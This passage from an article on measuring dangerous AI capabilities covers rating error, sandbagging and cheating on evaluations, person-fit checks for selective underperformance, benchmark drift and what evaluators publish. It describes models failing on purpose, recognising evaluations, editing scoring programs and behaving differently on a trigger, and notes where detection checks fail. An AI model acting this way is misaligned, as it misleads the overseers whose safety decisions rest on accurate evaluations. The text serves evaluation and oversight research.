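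The danger level also depends on how often a model has to succeed. Setting it at the items' difficulty assumes that a model becomes dangerous at a 50% pass rate. A model with an ability of 0.7, the lowest estimate in the first table, would still pass 21% of the time. An attacker who needed only one success and could make ten independent attempts would succeed 91% of the time. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but an attacker who can retry many times may not need a model with an ability of 2.

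Some dangers require near-perfect reliability, such as a long covert operation in which one mistake would expose the model. Evaluators can't measure such high reliability accurately. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and the fitted curve would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. A low measured reliability therefore doesn't show that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous.

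### Errors that more items don't fix

The percentages so far account only for chance variation in the results and the choice of prior. They assume that the model had suitable tools, performed to the best of its ability, and legitimately solved every task it passed.

Weak elicitation violates the first assumption. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger level, so it should pass half of the items, but a poor scaffold halves its odds of passing. It will pass a third of them, which is two in six or 20 in 60. After 60 items, an evaluator using either of the narrower priors would put the chance that the model is above the level below 1%. The extra items make the evaluator more confident in a rating that is 0.7 logits too low.

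The evaluator can estimate the size of the error separately by running part of the test with a better scaffold, a larger token budget or more attempts, and measuring how much the rating rises. If a gain of 0.7 logits is plausible, the evaluator should add it to the rating's upper bound. After 20 passes in 60 items, the bound is about 1.7 or 1.8 logits, depending on the prior. Adding 0.7 raises it to about 2.4 or 2.5, above the danger level.

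Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also lowers a model's rating. It is harder to measure than the effect of a weak scaffold, because a model that fails on purpose may also do so with a better one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as related limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

Cheating usually raises ratings, as leaked answers do. An agent might edit the program that scores its work, or find the solution in a file it was not supposed to open.

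The effect on a rating depends on how often the model cheats and how the evaluator scores those runs. Suppose a model would honestly pass half of the items, and cheats equally often on those it could and couldn't have solved. The cheating rates in this table are invented:

| Runs with cheating | Rating error if every cheat counts as a pass | Rating error if every cheat counts as a fail |
|---|---|---|
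| 1% | +3 Elo points | −3 |
| 5% | +17 | −17 |
| 60% | +241 | −241 |

Scoring cheats as fails makes the rating too low, because the model could have solved some of those items honestly. For a model that cheats in 60% of runs, scoring cheats as fails gives a rating about 480 points lower than scoring them as passes.

The error from undetected cheating is larger for a weak model. A model with an ability of 0 would pass 12% of the items of difficulty 2 without cheating. If it cheated successfully in 60% of runs, it would pass 65% overall and get a rating of 2.6, well above the danger level.

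A better approach is to read the run records, close the loophole and rerun the affected items. The evaluator should keep the original records, because an agent that broke into the scoring program may have shown a hacking skill that belongs in its cybersecurity rating, even though it has not shown that it can do the assigned task.

Errors in opposite directions may not cancel. A model could underperform on items that test a dangerous capability and cheat on ordinary ones, which would make its general rating too high and its rating for that capability too low.

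### Person-fit: checking the pattern of results

A model that fails selectively may leave an odd pattern, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. A common one is

l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / SD(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the model's results at its estimated ability, and E(ℓ) and SD(ℓ) are the mean and standard deviation ℓ would have if the results followed the IRT curve. A strongly negative value means the results fit the curve badly.

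Suppose three models each take ten items, five of difficulty −2 and five of difficulty 2, and each passes five. Under the Rasch model, all three have a maximum-likelihood ability estimate of 0.

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | −4.7 |

The third model has an ordinary rating but an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers. It may have failed easy items on purpose or seen the answers to hard ones, and the statistic doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

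Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench items, using the maximum-caution prompts described earlier. Those prompts raised the models' ratings, so the experiment was about hiding unsafe behaviour rather than skill. The caution applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, with about 30 runs of each kind. The researchers set the cutoff to wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

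Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. Both figures stayed at 80% or higher with every version of the prompt. Person-fit flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a model that changes its behaviour uniformly looks like a normal model with a different ability.

Comparing the model's new rating with its old one worked much better for the uniformly cautious runs, catching 84% of them with a 40-item test. This comparison is less sensitive to selective caution, which moved the rating by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, far less than uniform caution did. The two checks therefore complement each other, and together they caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

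The second check requires a past rating of the same model, which a new model doesn't have. Its predecessor's rating is a poor substitute because the evaluator expects the two to differ. A developer could instead use ratings from earlier training checkpoints. A sudden drop between checkpoints would be suspicious, but a model that was already underperforming at the first test would show no drop. Uniform underperformance by a new model is therefore the hardest case for both checks.

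False alarms are another problem. If 5% of models underperform selectively, and the check catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest, about two thirds of the flagged models will not have underperformed selectively. New models may trigger more false alarms than old ones, because a model that is unusually strong in one subject and weak in another can produce a strange pattern without selective underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need fresh calibration. A flag is a reason to inspect the runs, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the model performed to its full ability.

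All of these results come from models that followed a prompt. The researchers didn't test models trained to vary their behaviour, which they expect to be harder to catch, or any model that deliberately failed a capability test.

A related check can show whether an old rating still applies to a hosted model. The researchers compared an online service's answers with those it had given two months earlier. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 33.6% of the scored results differed, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. The model's behaviour had changed under the same service name, so a safety decision based on the old rating would have relied on measurements of a different system.

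### What to publish with an early rating

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 selected AI systems, to assess whether it can support dated forecasts. The audit's questions apply equally well to a safety threshold: what quantity is the target, whether the measurements that the argument connects come from the same systems, how old and new versions of a benchmark relate, what protocol and resources the testers used, and how independent the sources are.

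Fixed-benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of tasks those items represent. NIST AI 800-3, the US standards agency's guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, makes the same distinction. A safety decision usually depends on generalized accuracy, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's items.

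A test can measure accuracy on its own tasks much more precisely than accuracy on similar tasks. If a model attempts each of 40 tasks six times, and its results vary between tasks and runs as much as estimated earlier for GPT-5, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points for accuracy on those 40 tasks but 6.7 points for accuracy on tasks like them. An evaluator who publishes the 1.9-point figure as the margin of error for a dangerous capability makes the test look more than three times as precise as it is.

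A safety threshold may stay in use after the benchmark it was written for has been replaced. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original suite and its January 2026 replacement. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's horizon was four times another's on the old suite, the fitted line predicts a ratio of about 5.3 on the new one. A developer can't apply a threshold in hours from the old suite to the new one without adjusting it. Seven models are too few to settle the conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31.

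On protocol and resources, Costa points to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, which combined IRT ratings with fixed scaffolds, token budgets and measured costs. This information helps readers judge whether a low rating might reflect a small budget.

Agreement between sources can be misleading. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit (73%). Those measurements share tasks and methods, so they can share errors. Two ratings that put a model below a danger level are much better evidence if different groups wrote the tasks.

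Developers often state their conclusions in words. One of the main claims in Anthropic's report is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Someone could reasonably call both the 3% and the 26% in the six-item example "unlikely", but they lead to different decisions when a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

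A rule that requires ruling out danger comes closer to using an upper bound on ability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. It must still specify a confidence level, since an upper bound of 1.9 rules out an ability of 2 at the 95% level but not at 99%.

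A useful report on the six-item test would give the two passes, the items' difficulties and how the evaluator estimated them. It would also give the chance of a threshold crossing and the upper bound under each prior. It would list the allowance for weak elicitation separately, because that rests on judgement rather than on the six results. It would count refusals, crashed runs and suspected cheating separately from passes and fails. Missing data can mislead even in a simple survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative in its survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

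In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting a verdict. This would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out complete openness. Test items are another exception, because of the risk of leaks.

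The terms of access determine how much an evaluator can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although it removed nothing. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced that month, six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't block their conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of information and has the final say on what falls into those categories, but METR may state publicly how much access and information it received.
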